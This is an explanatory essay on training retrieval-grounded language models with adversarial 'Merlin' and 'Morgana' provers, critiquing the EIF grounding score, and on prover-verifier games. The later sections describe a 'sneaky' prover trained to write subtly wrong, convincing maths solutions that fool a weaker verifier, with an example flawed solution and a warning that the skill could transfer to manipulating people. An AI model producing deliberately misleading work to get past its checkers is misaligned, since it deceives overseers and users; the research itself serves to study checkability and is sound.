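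Arthur now reads the original context, Merlin's and Morgana's, and the training software computes a loss, a number that measures how far his probabilities are from the desired answers:

loss = w_orig × L_orig + w_Me × L_Me + w_Mo × L_Mo.

Each L is based on cross-entropy, which is −ln p when Arthur gives the desired answer probability p. It is zero if he is certain of the desired answer and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The weights are 0.25 for the original context, 0.5 for Merlin's and 0.25 for Morgana's. (In the December 2025 version of the paper, all three were equal.)

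If Arthur gives "too late" a probability of 0.70 on the original context and 0.90 on Merlin's, the losses are 0.36 and 0.11. On Morgana's context, he gives "too late" 0.10, abstention 0.10 and "in time" 0.80. If abstention is the desired answer there, the loss is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. The weighted sum is about 0.72, and Morgana's context accounts for 80% of it. The update to Arthur's parameters therefore mostly makes him less likely to answer "in time" when the text contains no deadline for notice.

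### Two definitions of soundness

In the 2026 paper, Arthur is sound on Morgana's context if he either abstains or gives the correct answer. This follows Wäldchen and colleagues, who counted only a wrong class as an error. It also makes sense because Morgana doesn't always remove the evidence. If the ten-day limit still appears in an annex, "too late" is a grounded answer and Arthur shouldn't be penalized for giving it.

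Parcalabescu's later account uses strict soundness, which counts only abstention as success. She argues that the looser rule rewards a model for answering correctly after the evidence is removed, when it is probably answering from memory. Deiseroth and colleagues saw signs of this before training. When they hid the entire context, the probability of the correct answer rose again, which they attributed to the model falling back on what it had memorised.

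The loose definition wrongly credits answers from memory, while the strict one wrongly penalises correct answers based on evidence that Morgana failed to hide. The same model can therefore have two quite different soundness scores, though the strict score is never higher than the loose one on the same contexts.

The definitions also lead to different training targets. In the December 2025 version, Morgana's loss is the average of two cross-entropies, one for the correct answer and one for abstention:

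L_Mo = ½(−ln p_true − ln p_reject).

Deiseroth and colleagues intend this to encourage either response over a wrong answer. But an average penalises Arthur for giving either one a low probability, so the loss is lowest when he splits his probability evenly between them. Suppose he learns to abstain on Morgana's contract with probability 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each of the other answers. A user would want this, but his loss is 2.31, about the same as the 2.30 he got for answering "in time" 80% of the time. The formula also trains him to say "too late" without having seen a deadline. With abstention as the only target, as in the later account, his loss would be 0.02.

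Morgana's selection rule also differs between the two accounts. The paper gives each prover a separate score, while Parcalabescu describes a single ranking by effect on the correct answer, with Merlin and Morgana choosing from opposite ends. Both rules produce the same contexts in the contract example, but they can produce different ones once Arthur has learned to abstain. Suppose hiding the ten-day limit now makes him abstain with probability 0.90 and answer wrongly with probability 0.05. Under the paper's rule, hiding the limit scores only 0.05 for Morgana, so she may leave it in place and hide something else. Under the single ranking she still hides it, because doing so sharply lowers the probability of the correct answer, "too late".

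In the paper's tests after training, Morgana no longer reliably removed the evidence, and her selection rule may partly explain why. Deiseroth and colleagues say her choices can become uninformed guesses because Arthur has become harder to mislead. If so, strict soundness, which assumes that the evidence is gone, suits the single ranking better.

### Why guessing and abstaining both lose

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025) proposes discouraging the guessing that accuracy scores reward by giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error scores -1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. This discourages blind guesses, but a model that is sure of an answer from memory can still ignore the documents. Making abstention the target on Morgana's context penalizes that model too.

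The weights show how much each strategy costs. Suppose Arthur knows the answer to every question, and compare four ways he might behave, using the 2026 weights and abstention as the target on Morgana's context:

| Arthur's behaviour | Loss |
|---|---|
| Answers with probability 0.99 on every context | 1.16 |
| Abstains with probability 0.99 on every context | 3.46 |
| Abstains with probability 0.25 on every context | 0.56 |
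| Does the right thing with probability 0.99 on each context | 0.01 |

The third row shows the lowest loss Arthur can reach if he can't tell the contexts apart. If he abstains at the same rate r everywhere, his loss is −0.75 ln(1 − r) − 0.25 ln r, which reaches its minimum of 0.56 when r equals Morgana's weight, 0.25. To bring the loss close to zero, he has to tell the contexts apart by their evidence.

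The weights determine how cautious Arthur is. By the same calculation, if Morgana's weight were 0.5, an Arthur who couldn't tell the contexts apart would do best to abstain half the time. In training, the weight matters most when the evidence is partial or hard to read. Raising it makes Arthur abstain more often in these cases, and lowering it makes him answer more often and get some wrong. The averaged loss of December 2025 makes him less cautious than its weights suggest, because half of Morgana's weight rewards the correct answer.

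Parcalabescu considers the choice of weights a product decision, since it depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one. Setting the original context's weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, which serves as the baseline in the experiments. The baseline gets examples of abstention only if someone has labelled unanswerable questions in the dataset. Morgana creates such examples from answerable questions, which a company's archive can supply in large numbers even if nobody has labelled the unanswerable ones.

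### Training with rewards

Parcalabescu also describes a version that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones. Merlin and Morgana prepare the contexts as before, but Arthur now writes several answers to each. He earns a reward for answering correctly on the original context and Merlin's, and for abstaining on Morgana's.

Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares answers to the same context with each other. Suppose Arthur writes eight answers to Morgana's version of the contract, of which two abstain and six say "in time". If abstaining gets a reward of 1 and answering gets 0, the average reward is 0.25. The abstentions are 0.75 above the average and the guesses 0.25 below, so the update makes abstentions more likely and guesses less likely. If all eight answers said "in time", every reward would equal the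 average and Arthur would learn nothing from this context. GRPO can therefore reinforce abstaining only if the model already abstains occasionally.

Reinforcement learning often needs either a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's preferences, or a dataset in which people have marked the unanswerable questions. This version needs neither, because the type of context determines whether Arthur should answer or abstain. It still needs the dataset's answer key to judge whether an answer is correct. The accuracy of the reward also depends on the quality of the contexts. For example, if Morgana leaves the evidence in a context, Arthur gets a reward for abstaining when he should have answered. Aleph Alpha used this version to train an internal 30-billion-parameter model.

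### Set-up and cost

For the paper, Deiseroth and colleagues trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. The questions came from three public datasets:

- **SQuAD2.0** asks about single paragraphs, and some of its questions have no answer in the paragraph.
- **HotpotQA** requires facts from more than one document.
- **TriviaQA** pairs trivia questions with web text that is often only loosely relevant.

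Every model, including the baselines, got the same instruction to answer only if the context contained the answer and to write "Reject" otherwise, so any difference between them comes from training rather than the prompt.

Training lasted only about 200 steps and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and learns a small correction to some of its matrices. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, one with eight columns and one with eight rows. Together they contain 32,768 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the full matrix.

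The extra training time comes mainly from hiding units one at a time. An ordinary fine-tuning step on the 1-billion-parameter model took about 6 seconds. Preparing the contexts added about 3 seconds when the units were sentences and 22 seconds when they were tokens, since a document has many more tokens than sentences. The results were similar, so sentences seem the better choice. These times depend on having many processors, and Deiseroth and colleagues used 64 GPUs. The finished model runs without the provers, so it answers with no added delay.

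Parcalabescu writes that the provers always work against the current Arthur, but in the paper they work against a slightly earlier version. Each processor prepares contexts for eight examples and then uses them two at a time, so Arthur has changed a little by the time he receives the last ones. Deiseroth and colleagues chose this to stop the provers from reacting to every small fluctuation in his parameters.

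The method seems to have kept developing after the paper's revision in January 2026. Parcalabescu's account gives the work a new subtitle and adds two datasets, a 32-billion-parameter model, strict soundness and the reward-based training.

### Training the retriever

Arthur can abstain when the retriever misses the deciding clause, but the user would rather have the clause. Deiseroth and colleagues reuse the provers' contexts to train the retriever as well. A retriever of this kind turns the question and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. Training uses a contrastive loss:

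loss = −ln(Σ_positive e^(s/τ) / Σ_all e^(s/τ)).

Here s is the similarity between the question and a document, and τ (the temperature) controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The positives are documents that contain the answer, and the second sum also includes the negatives, which don't. The loss falls as the positives become more similar to the question relative to the negatives.

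Unrelated negatives soon become too easy for the retriever. In an invented example, the full contract has a similarity of 0.80, an unrelated document has 0.30, and τ is 0.05. The loss is then about 0.00005, so the retriever learns almost nothing from this pair. Adding Morgana's version of the contract to the pool, with a similarity of 0.78, raises the loss to 0.51. Apart from the ten-day clause, the two versions share most of their text, so the retriever has to respond to that clause to reduce the loss.

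Whether a prover's context enters the pool depends on Arthur's response. Merlin's version is added as a positive if Arthur answers correctly from it. Morgana's version replaces one of the ordinary negatives if Arthur answers wrongly or abstains. If Arthur still answers correctly, the procedure leaves her version out, which makes sense because it may still contain the evidence. But Arthur may also have answered from memory, in which case the retriever loses a useful negative.

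For SQuAD and HotpotQA, the pool also contained hard negatives that Deiseroth and colleagues made by deleting the sentence with the answer or replacing it with one from elsewhere. An untrained retriever rated these almost as similar to the question as the true document. Making them requires annotations that show where the answer is, which TriviaQA lacks. Morgana's contexts don't need these annotations, so they can provide hard negatives for datasets without them.

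The retriever trained with both provers' contexts learned faster and ranked the right document higher than the baseline did. On SQuAD it also did better than one trained with Morgana's contexts alone. But Deiseroth and colleagues first weakened the retriever, keeping only its first ten layers and resetting their parameters, because the full version often did too well for any improvement to show. The benefit for a strong retriever could be much smaller.

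## What does the grounding score certify, and what does it assume?

After training, a developer can run Merlin and Morgana on test questions and measure Arthur's completeness and soundness. Deiseroth and colleagues combine the two rates into a grounding score, the Explained Information Fraction (EIF). Parcalabescu describes it as the share of the answer that provably came from the document, but the mathematics supports a narrower claim, and only under several assumptions.

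### From two error rates to a fraction

Wäldchen and colleagues proved their bound for two classes, but an open question has countless possible answers. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore mark each answer as correct or incorrect. If the two outcomes are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. They also set κ, α and B to 1, which shortens the bound to

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − ε_s/(1 − ε_c + ε_s).

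The total subtracted from 1 is the effective error, ε_eff. It combines Arthur's failures to answer from good evidence with his wrong answers when the evidence is gone. If the two error rates are equal, the denominator is 1 and ε_eff is simply their sum. The certified information is the part of the bit that remains:

certified information = 1 − H(ε_eff).

With 90% completeness and 90% soundness, ε_eff is 0.20 and its entropy is 0.72 bit, so 0.28 bit remains. At 85% each, 0.12 bit remains, and at 75% each, none does. Below 75%, the formula is misleading because the entropy curve is symmetric around 0.5. At 60% each, ε_eff is 0.80 and the formula again gives 0.28 bit, although a precision of at least 0.20 guarantees no information. Any ε_eff above 0.5 therefore has to count as zero bits.

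The EIF divides the certified information by the information in Arthur's own answers. This depends on coverage, C, the share of questions he answers correctly from the full context. For two equally likely answers and an Arthur who errs equally often on both, the calculation is the same as for the adviser in the first section:

EIF = (1 − H(ε_eff)) / (1 − H(C)).

A model that is right 90% of the time has 0.53 bit of information, so certifying 0.28 bit gives an EIF of 0.52. Deiseroth and colleagues also give a weaker case, in which a model that is right 70% of the time has 0.12 bit. Completeness and soundness of 80% then certify 0.03 bit, for an EIF of 0.25.

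### Why the main score uses only correct answers

This fraction is problematic because its denominator changes with the model. In the table below, the certified amount stays at 0.28 bit and only accuracy on the full context varies.

| Accuracy | Information in Arthur's answers | EIF |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 bit | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.53 bit | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.28 bit | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.12 bit | 2.34 |

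The least accurate model gets the highest score, and 2.34 cannot be a share because a share cannot exceed 1. This can happen because Merlin has access to the right answer when it chooses what to hide. By removing distracting text, Merlin can make Arthur more accurate than with the full context.

The formula also treats 50% accuracy on open questions as no information, which makes the EIF divide by zero. But a model that answers half of them correctly has a good deal of information, since a blind guess would almost never succeed.

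Deiseroth and colleagues therefore define a conditional score. They keep only the questions that Arthur answers correctly from the full context and measure both errors on those. Coverage within this group is 100%, so the denominator is always 1 bit:

conditional EIF = 1 − H(ε_eff).

If completeness and soundness are both 90% on these questions, the score is 0.28, with no further division. Parcalabescu reports conditional scores, mostly between 0.55 and 0.6. A score of 0.55 corresponds to an ε_eff of about 0.09, or roughly 95% completeness and 95% soundness.

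Scoring only the questions a model answers correctly is meant to measure whether its answers are grounded without also measuring how capable it is. As a result, wrong answers don't affect the score. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 400, and both have 90% completeness and soundness on the questions they get right. Both score 0.28. But the second model got 600 questions wrong or abstained on them, and its wrong answers may include the unsupported guesses that a user wants to avoid. Anyone comparing the two models therefore needs to see coverage as well as the score. In practice, users also have no answer key to check whether the score covers a given question.

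Low coverage also makes the score less certain. With 400 examples per class instead of 1,000, the margin that Wäldchen and colleagues add for sampling error grows from about 0.047 to about 0.074. Adding the larger margin to both of the second model's errors lowers its certified amount from 0.28 to 0.07 bit.

### Answers from memory

In Wäldchen and colleagues' game, Arthur receives only the feature that a prover selects. A language model also receives the question and may have memorized the answer from its training data, so the choice between loose and strict soundness matters much more than it first appears to.

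Suppose Arthur has memorised every answer in the test and ignores the documents. He answers correctly whether he is given the full context, Merlin's or Morgana's. Under the loose definition, both his error rates are zero and his conditional score is 1, the maximum. Keeping only the questions he answers correctly doesn't change this, because he answers all of them correctly.

Under the strict definition, his soundness error is 100%, so his ε_eff is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and his score is zero, as it should be. An Arthur who answers 10% of the questions from memory and behaves perfectly on the rest would still score 1 under the loose definition but 0.56 under the strict one.

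Therefore, only the strict score can support a claim about where answers came from. The bound still holds with the strict score, which can only raise ε_s and lower the certified amount.

### How a weak adversary affects the score

Merlin and Morgana choose which sentences to hide using a quick ranking, so either can miss a better selection. Parcalabescu argues that "a weak Morgana does not make the number wrong, only pessimistic", and that a better selection method could only raise the score.

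If Merlin chooses badly and ε_c rises from 0.05 to 0.10 while ε_s stays at 0.05, the certified amount falls from 0.53 to 0.38 bit. Wäldchen and colleagues saw a similar effect in one of their experiments with handwritten digits. Merlin had to learn from the training images how to choose pixels, while Morgana could search each test image directly, and the bound was pessimistic.

Under the theorem, a weak Morgana has the opposite effect and raises the score, because every opportunity she misses makes Arthur look safer. Suppose a strong adversary would fool him on 10% of the test questions and Morgana finds only half of those cases, so the measured ε_s is 0.05. With ε_c also at 0.05 and α assumed to be 1, the formula certifies 0.53 bit. The correct α is about 0.5, which gives about 0.40 bit.

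Parcalabescu's reply is partly right, because strict soundness penalises Arthur for answering from evidence that Morgana failed to hide, which makes the score too low. But Morgana can also make the score too high by hiding too much. Suppose that in the supplier contract she hides both the ten-day clause and the clause about writing, leaving only the text about warehouse delivery and storage. Arthur can easily see that this doesn't settle the question, so he abstains. If she had left the clause about writing, he might have answered "in time", which strict soundness would have penalised. Which effect is larger depends on the documents and on the rule she uses to choose sentences.

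Deiseroth and colleagues defend their choice of α by arguing that both provers use AtMan and so have equal strength. But the same method can succeed more often at one task than at the other. If a contract repeats the deadline in an annex, Merlin has to keep only one copy, while Morgana has to find and hide both, so α is below 1 even though they use the same method.

They do accept that a test result depends on both Arthur's robustness and the quality of the explanation method. High soundness may mean that Arthur resists misleading contexts, or that Morgana is bad at finding them. The second is a particular risk for the final score, because the developer measures it after training, when Morgana's selections may have become guesswork.

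Parcalabescu reports that AtMan and an exhaustive search agree closely about which sentences matter. This is reassuring, but it doesn't directly give α. A better check would compare how often Arthur answers wrongly under each adversary. This is practical for short texts, since a ten-sentence document with six sentences hidden allows 210 selections, but it wouldn't show whether AtMan does as well on long files.

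### Evidence that clusters in a few documents

The score also assumes that κ is close to 1. In the 90% case, a κ of 2 halves the certified amount to 0.14 bit, and a κ of 6 reduces it to zero, even if Morgana is as strong as Merlin. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of possible features in one input, but this bound is too loose to be useful here. With 24 of 40 sentences hidden, it is about 63 billion. The true κ is surely far lower, but nobody has measured it for these datasets.

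Deiseroth and colleagues give several reasons for assuming that κ is small. They use thousands of random samples, and they argue that κ would be large only in malformed data, such as data with many conflicting statements, which a developer could filter out beforehand. They add that keeping only correctly answered questions probably removes many such cases, and that adversarial training makes Arthur less likely to rely on the correlations that remain.

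The first argument is too optimistic about ordinary documents. Six supplier contracts might each set a different deadline for reporting defects, with a late notice under each. A seventh document, a framework agreement, lists all six deadlines for different kinds of goods, and the notice under it is in time. Every deadline clause then appears once with the answer "too late" and once with the answer "in time". No clause on its own gives any information about the answer, and κ is 6, as in the fish and fruit example, even though nothing is wrong with the framework agreement.

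In practice, the question would usually name the goods, so Arthur could pick the right deadline. This is a reason to expect a much smaller κ than the contracts alone suggest, but it is not a measurement of κ.

Keeping only correct answers could remove the framework agreement if Arthur gets it wrong. The score would then improve because it covers fewer questions, and the loss would show up in coverage. Training can't lower κ, because κ is defined by the worst set of features in the data. At most, training can steer Merlin and Arthur away from that set.

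### What the second class is

Wäldchen and colleagues' theorem requires inputs of two classes, such as boats and islands. Marking answers as correct or incorrect divides the outputs into two classes, but not the questions. The desired response to every answerable question is the correct answer, so if "correct" is the class, every example belongs to it, and there is no uncertainty about the class for the evidence to remove. The true mutual information is then zero, but the formula can give a value of up to 1 bit.

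Deiseroth and colleagues reply that a developer can directly influence the class balance by resampling the evaluation set, so they treat the classes as equal. Resampling can turn a 90:10 split into an even one, but it doesn't work if one class has no examples.

The questions that Arthur answers wrongly could serve as the second class. There are usually enough of them to balance the set, but the conditional score removes them all. The second class could instead be questions that the documents don't answer. An evenly split set would then contain 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the documents answer the question. This fits the purpose of the training better, but abstention would become the right response for one class, whereas the theorem treats it as a neutral "don't know". This option also requires unanswerable questions, which HotpotQA lacks.

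The theorem applies most naturally to questions with two real answers, such as whether a notice was in time or too late. Morgana then has a definite wrong answer to aim for, and if the test set has equal numbers of each answer, Arthur has a full bit of information to find. A developer could bring open questions closer to this form by proposing answers, half of them correct, and asking Arthur whether each one is correct.

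Resampling the test set to an even split also means the result doesn't apply directly to users whose questions are split unevenly. If 90% of their questions belong to one class, there is only 0.47 bit of uncertainty about the class to begin with.

For open questions, the score works better as a strict summary of completeness and soundness than as a literal count of bits. It is useful as a summary because a high value for one rate can't hide a low value for the other. Completeness of 99% and soundness of 40% average about 70%, but they give a conditional score of only 0.04. The score can't show that 55% of an answer's words, or 55% of a model's answers, came from the documents.

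### One answer or the average answer

Precision in the theorem is an average over inputs, so the bound doesn't support Parcalabescu's claim that a number of this kind "applies to a single answer after the fact". An average of 0.80 could mean that 60% of the pieces of evidence determine the class completely while the other 40% are no better than a coin toss.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a result for individual features, but it helps little. For the 90% case, it guarantees only that at least half of the features have a precision of 0.60 or more, and a feature with a precision of 0.60 carries 0.03 bit of information. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.90 for 95% of features would require an average precision of at least 0.995, and therefore completeness and soundness of about 99.75% each. Even then, the result would not identify which features are in the remaining 5%.

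The average is also specific to the questions used to measure it. A model that scores well on Wikipedia articles may do worse on a company's contracts, where the wording differs and the deciding clause may be pages away from the terms it depends on. The company would have to measure completeness and soundness again on its own documents, with an answer key for the test questions.

Merlin can't choose the evidence for a user's question because it needs the right answer to do so. A developer could test a single answer by hiding the sentences that most affect it and checking whether Arthur then abstains. This would give some information about that answer, but the average score still wouldn't certify it.

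### False and contradictory documents

In Deiseroth and colleagues' method, Morgana only hides parts of the existing text, although they describe her as injecting misleading evidence. Hiding text can still mislead Arthur. If she hides single words, she can reverse a sentence by removing "not", and if she hides whole sentences, she can remove an exception and leave the rule. She can't add a forged amendment that extends the ten-day limit to twenty, so Arthur could have perfect soundness in her test and still accept the forgery as evidence.

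The proof depends on this restriction. Morgana can show Arthur a convincing feature only if the input already contains it, so features that fool him are rare when the evidence is good. An adversary who could write text could copy any clause that Merlin uses and insert it into any contract. Arthur would then have to accept the clause from both provers or reject it from both. Training on the text alone could not give him both high completeness and high soundness against that adversary.

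Real contradictions between documents cause a different problem, because the score can then penalise a grounded answer. Suppose the original clause sets a limit of ten days and an authentic amendment extends it to twenty, so a notice after fifteen days is in time. If Morgana hides the amendment, Arthur sees only the ten-day limit and answers "too late". His answer follows from the visible text, and he had no way to know about the amendment, but the test counts it as a soundness error because the answer key has "in time". The score also doesn't show that Arthur would choose the right document if he saw both.

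## How do prover-verifier games train a model to show reasoning that others can check?

A prover-verifier game trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game with two small neural networks and yes-or-no questions.

The verifier tries to give the right answer. The prover tries to get a "yes", whether or not "yes" is right. If x is the question and z is the prover's message,

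verifier's loss = −ln p(right answer | x, z)

prover's loss = −ln p("yes" | x, z).

A single prover therefore plays the roles of both Merlin and Morgana. When the right answer is "yes", both networks are rewarded for the same outcome, and the prover's best strategy is to send real evidence. When the right answer is "no", the prover sends the most convincing false evidence it can find. The aim is a verifier with perfect completeness and soundness.

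### Why the verifier has to commit first

A network's strategy is its set of parameters. The outcome depends on which network chooses its strategy first, and on whether a network has seen the question when it chooses. The possible orders give eight versions of the game. Anil and colleagues asked, for each version, whether an equilibrium, a state in which neither network gains by changing strategy, always gives a complete and sound way of checking proofs.

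In four versions of the game, the verifier sees the question before it chooses its strategy. It can then choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, so it doesn't need to read the proof.

If the prover chooses first and the question comes last, the prover does best by saying nothing useful. Suppose half of the questions have the answer "yes". If the messages are uninformative, the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of 0.5 each time, so the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier be 90% sure of the right answer, the prover's loss is 0.11 on the "yes" questions and 2.30 on the others, or 1.20 on average. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people stop trying to find out what is true.

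If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, good and useless protocols are both equilibria. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to improve them, and while the messages are uninformative, the verifier has no reason to read them.

In the two remaining versions, the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the question, knowing that the prover will then respond as well as it can. The prover will exploit any flaw in the rule, so the verifier does best with a rule that only real evidence satisfies. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of these two versions are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

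That proof requires the prover to always send the same message for the same question, and the verifier to be a mixture of deterministic rules. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show that without these restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. They restore the equivalence by scoring both players on their worst question instead of their average across questions. An average can hide a rare question on which the verifier is always fooled, but training for the worst case is much harder.

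### Tests with a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues tried the game on two toy problems. In the harder one, the prover sees a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the verifier has to determine whether the plus is blue. The verifier can see only part of the grid, so the prover sends it coordinates. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier checked that location and rejected patches that weren't blue pluses.

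A verifier may reach high accuracy during training by spotting some habit of its own prover rather than checking evidence. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier, then attacked it by training the prover further and, separately, by using an optimizer to adjust the messages directly. The verifier still recognised every blue plus. Its precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) was 1.0 against the prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages, compared with 0 for a verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover.

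That 0 can't be precision, because this verifier also recognised every blue plus and so gave some correct "yes" answers. The captions use "specificity", the share of "no" cases that a verifier rejects, and that term fits better. If the 0 is specificity, the cooperative verifier accepted every fake.

Training used the version of the game in which both networks choose at the same time, because its equilibria are easier to compute. The frozen-verifier test therefore also checks whether training settled on a bad equilibrium.

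### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models and school mathematics. Their verifier reads a problem and a complete written solution, then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the solution is to be correct. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the answer key. Perfect completeness requires every solution the prover writes to be correct and to score 1. This is stricter than in the earlier game, because the prover has to solve every problem as well as explain it. Perfect soundness requires the verifier to give a score of 0 to every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model family.

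The prover is one language model with two roles, set by its prompt. In the helpful role it should write a correct and convincing solution, h. In the sneaky role it should write an incorrect and convincing one, s. The prompt for the sneaky role asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer and tells the model not to point it out. Averaged over problems, the players' objectives are

verifier's loss = ½ l(v(h), correct(h)) + ½ l(v(s), correct(s))

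prover's reward = ½ r(v(h), correct(h)) + ½ r(v(s), 1 − correct(s)).

Here v is the verifier's score, "correct" is 1 or 0, and l is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy. The reward r must always be higher for a solution that fits the role than for one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit the role, r must increase with the verifier's score.

### What the theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier moves first, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases in which completeness and soundness hold. One direction of the proof is simple. If the verifier is complete and sound, no player can gain by changing its strategy, because the verifier's loss is already zero, the helpful prover already has the highest possible reward, and the sneaky prover gets a score of 0 for anything incorrect it writes.

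For the other direction, suppose an equilibrium is unsound, so some incorrect solution scores above 0. The sneaky prover could increase its reward by switching to that solution, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Similarly, if the helpful prover gets a problem wrong, it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution.

Both switches assume that the prover can write any solution to any problem. A real language model can't solve every problem and may never find the solution that would fool the verifier. It also samples its output at random, while the theorem covers only provers that always give the same response to a given problem. The proof also assumes that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium, which requires a verifier that can classify every solution correctly. The experiments are largely meant to test whether a small model can do that. Finally, training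 is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### The training rounds

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, starting with light training on human-written mathematics. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school word problems, then gave half of the combined set to the prover and half to the verifier. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
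2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to earn a reward based on this verifier's score and its assigned role.

Both models restart each round from their initial parameters, so only the verifier's training examples carry over. These include the tricks that fooled it in earlier rounds, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average earns −1. One above the average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses the difference if it doesn't. With invented scores for a batch of four, the rewards would be:

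| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 2.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

This reward breaks one of the theorem's conditions. In the sneaky column, the unconvincing incorrect solution earns less than the convincing correct one, even though only the incorrect one fits the role. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward to make the prover learn to be convincing first.

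They also tried a reward that follows the theory more closely, but it worked less well. It gave solutions that fit the role the verifier's score and gave the rest a fixed penalty. The helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could probably score solutions by style without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could easily tell the two roles apart throughout training with this reward. It could also do so in early rounds with the reward in the table, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

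### Accuracy and robustness

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for the game-trained prover and 80% for the comparison model, which was trained only to get the right final answer. OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the game achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the starting model was right about 40% of the time.

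The verifier became harder to fool from round to round. To measure this, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to attack it, using three rewards. Two of the attacks used role-based rewards and succeeded if 95% of the prover's solutions were incorrect and they scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third rewarded only the verifier's score and succeeded if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

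The verifier's size strongly affected how well it resisted attacks. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues didn't try standard methods for attacking language models, such as searching for strings of text that trigger errors.

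The game worked similarly for verifiers with between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. For example, one answer to a question about a father's age digressed into "useful notations" and ended with a dollar amount. A verifier this small may be unable to check the mathematics.

Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They caution that poorly chosen training settings could explain the failures at both extremes of verifier size.

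### What people could check in 45 seconds

The game does not use people's judgements for training. To test whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues paid 75 contractors to judge solutions as correct or incorrect. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and nobody told them whether their judgements were right. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements.

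Training for correctness alone made solutions much harder to judge. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. When the model was trained with the prover-verifier game instead, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, even though the prover solved many more problems.

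The game therefore prevented a loss of legibility, but it didn't make solutions easier to judge than the human-style ones it started from. It also raised accuracy less than ordinary training did. The contractors judged solutions only to problems that the models had solved both correctly and incorrectly. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues left out about a third of the problems because the 128 attempts at each were either all correct or all incorrect.

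The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. In one example that OpenAI published, the problem is to find the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna, so the answer is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. A reader can catch this error only by going back to the question.

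Kirchner and colleagues report that, in an earlier pilot, people became worse at spotting such flaws over the rounds. The ten participants judged the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue alone could have caused the decline, so the pilot can't show that the flaws had become subtler. A separate test with GPT-4 as the judge gives some evidence that they had. GPT-4 rated the average part of a sneaky solution as increasingly valid over the rounds, although it could still find at least one clearly bad part.

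Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training the sneaky role teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could carry over to manipulating people. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, both roles share the same parameters, so a developer who released the helpful prover would also release the sneaky one, which users could invoke by changing the prompt.

### The legibility tax

The 20-point gap between the two models is an example of a legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be checkable as well as correct. Kirchner and colleagues think their figure may overstate this tax. Their prover reasoned in the same text it presented as its solution, so pressure to keep that text simple may have limited its reasoning. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to keep its work readable, and having another turn the result into a readable solution.

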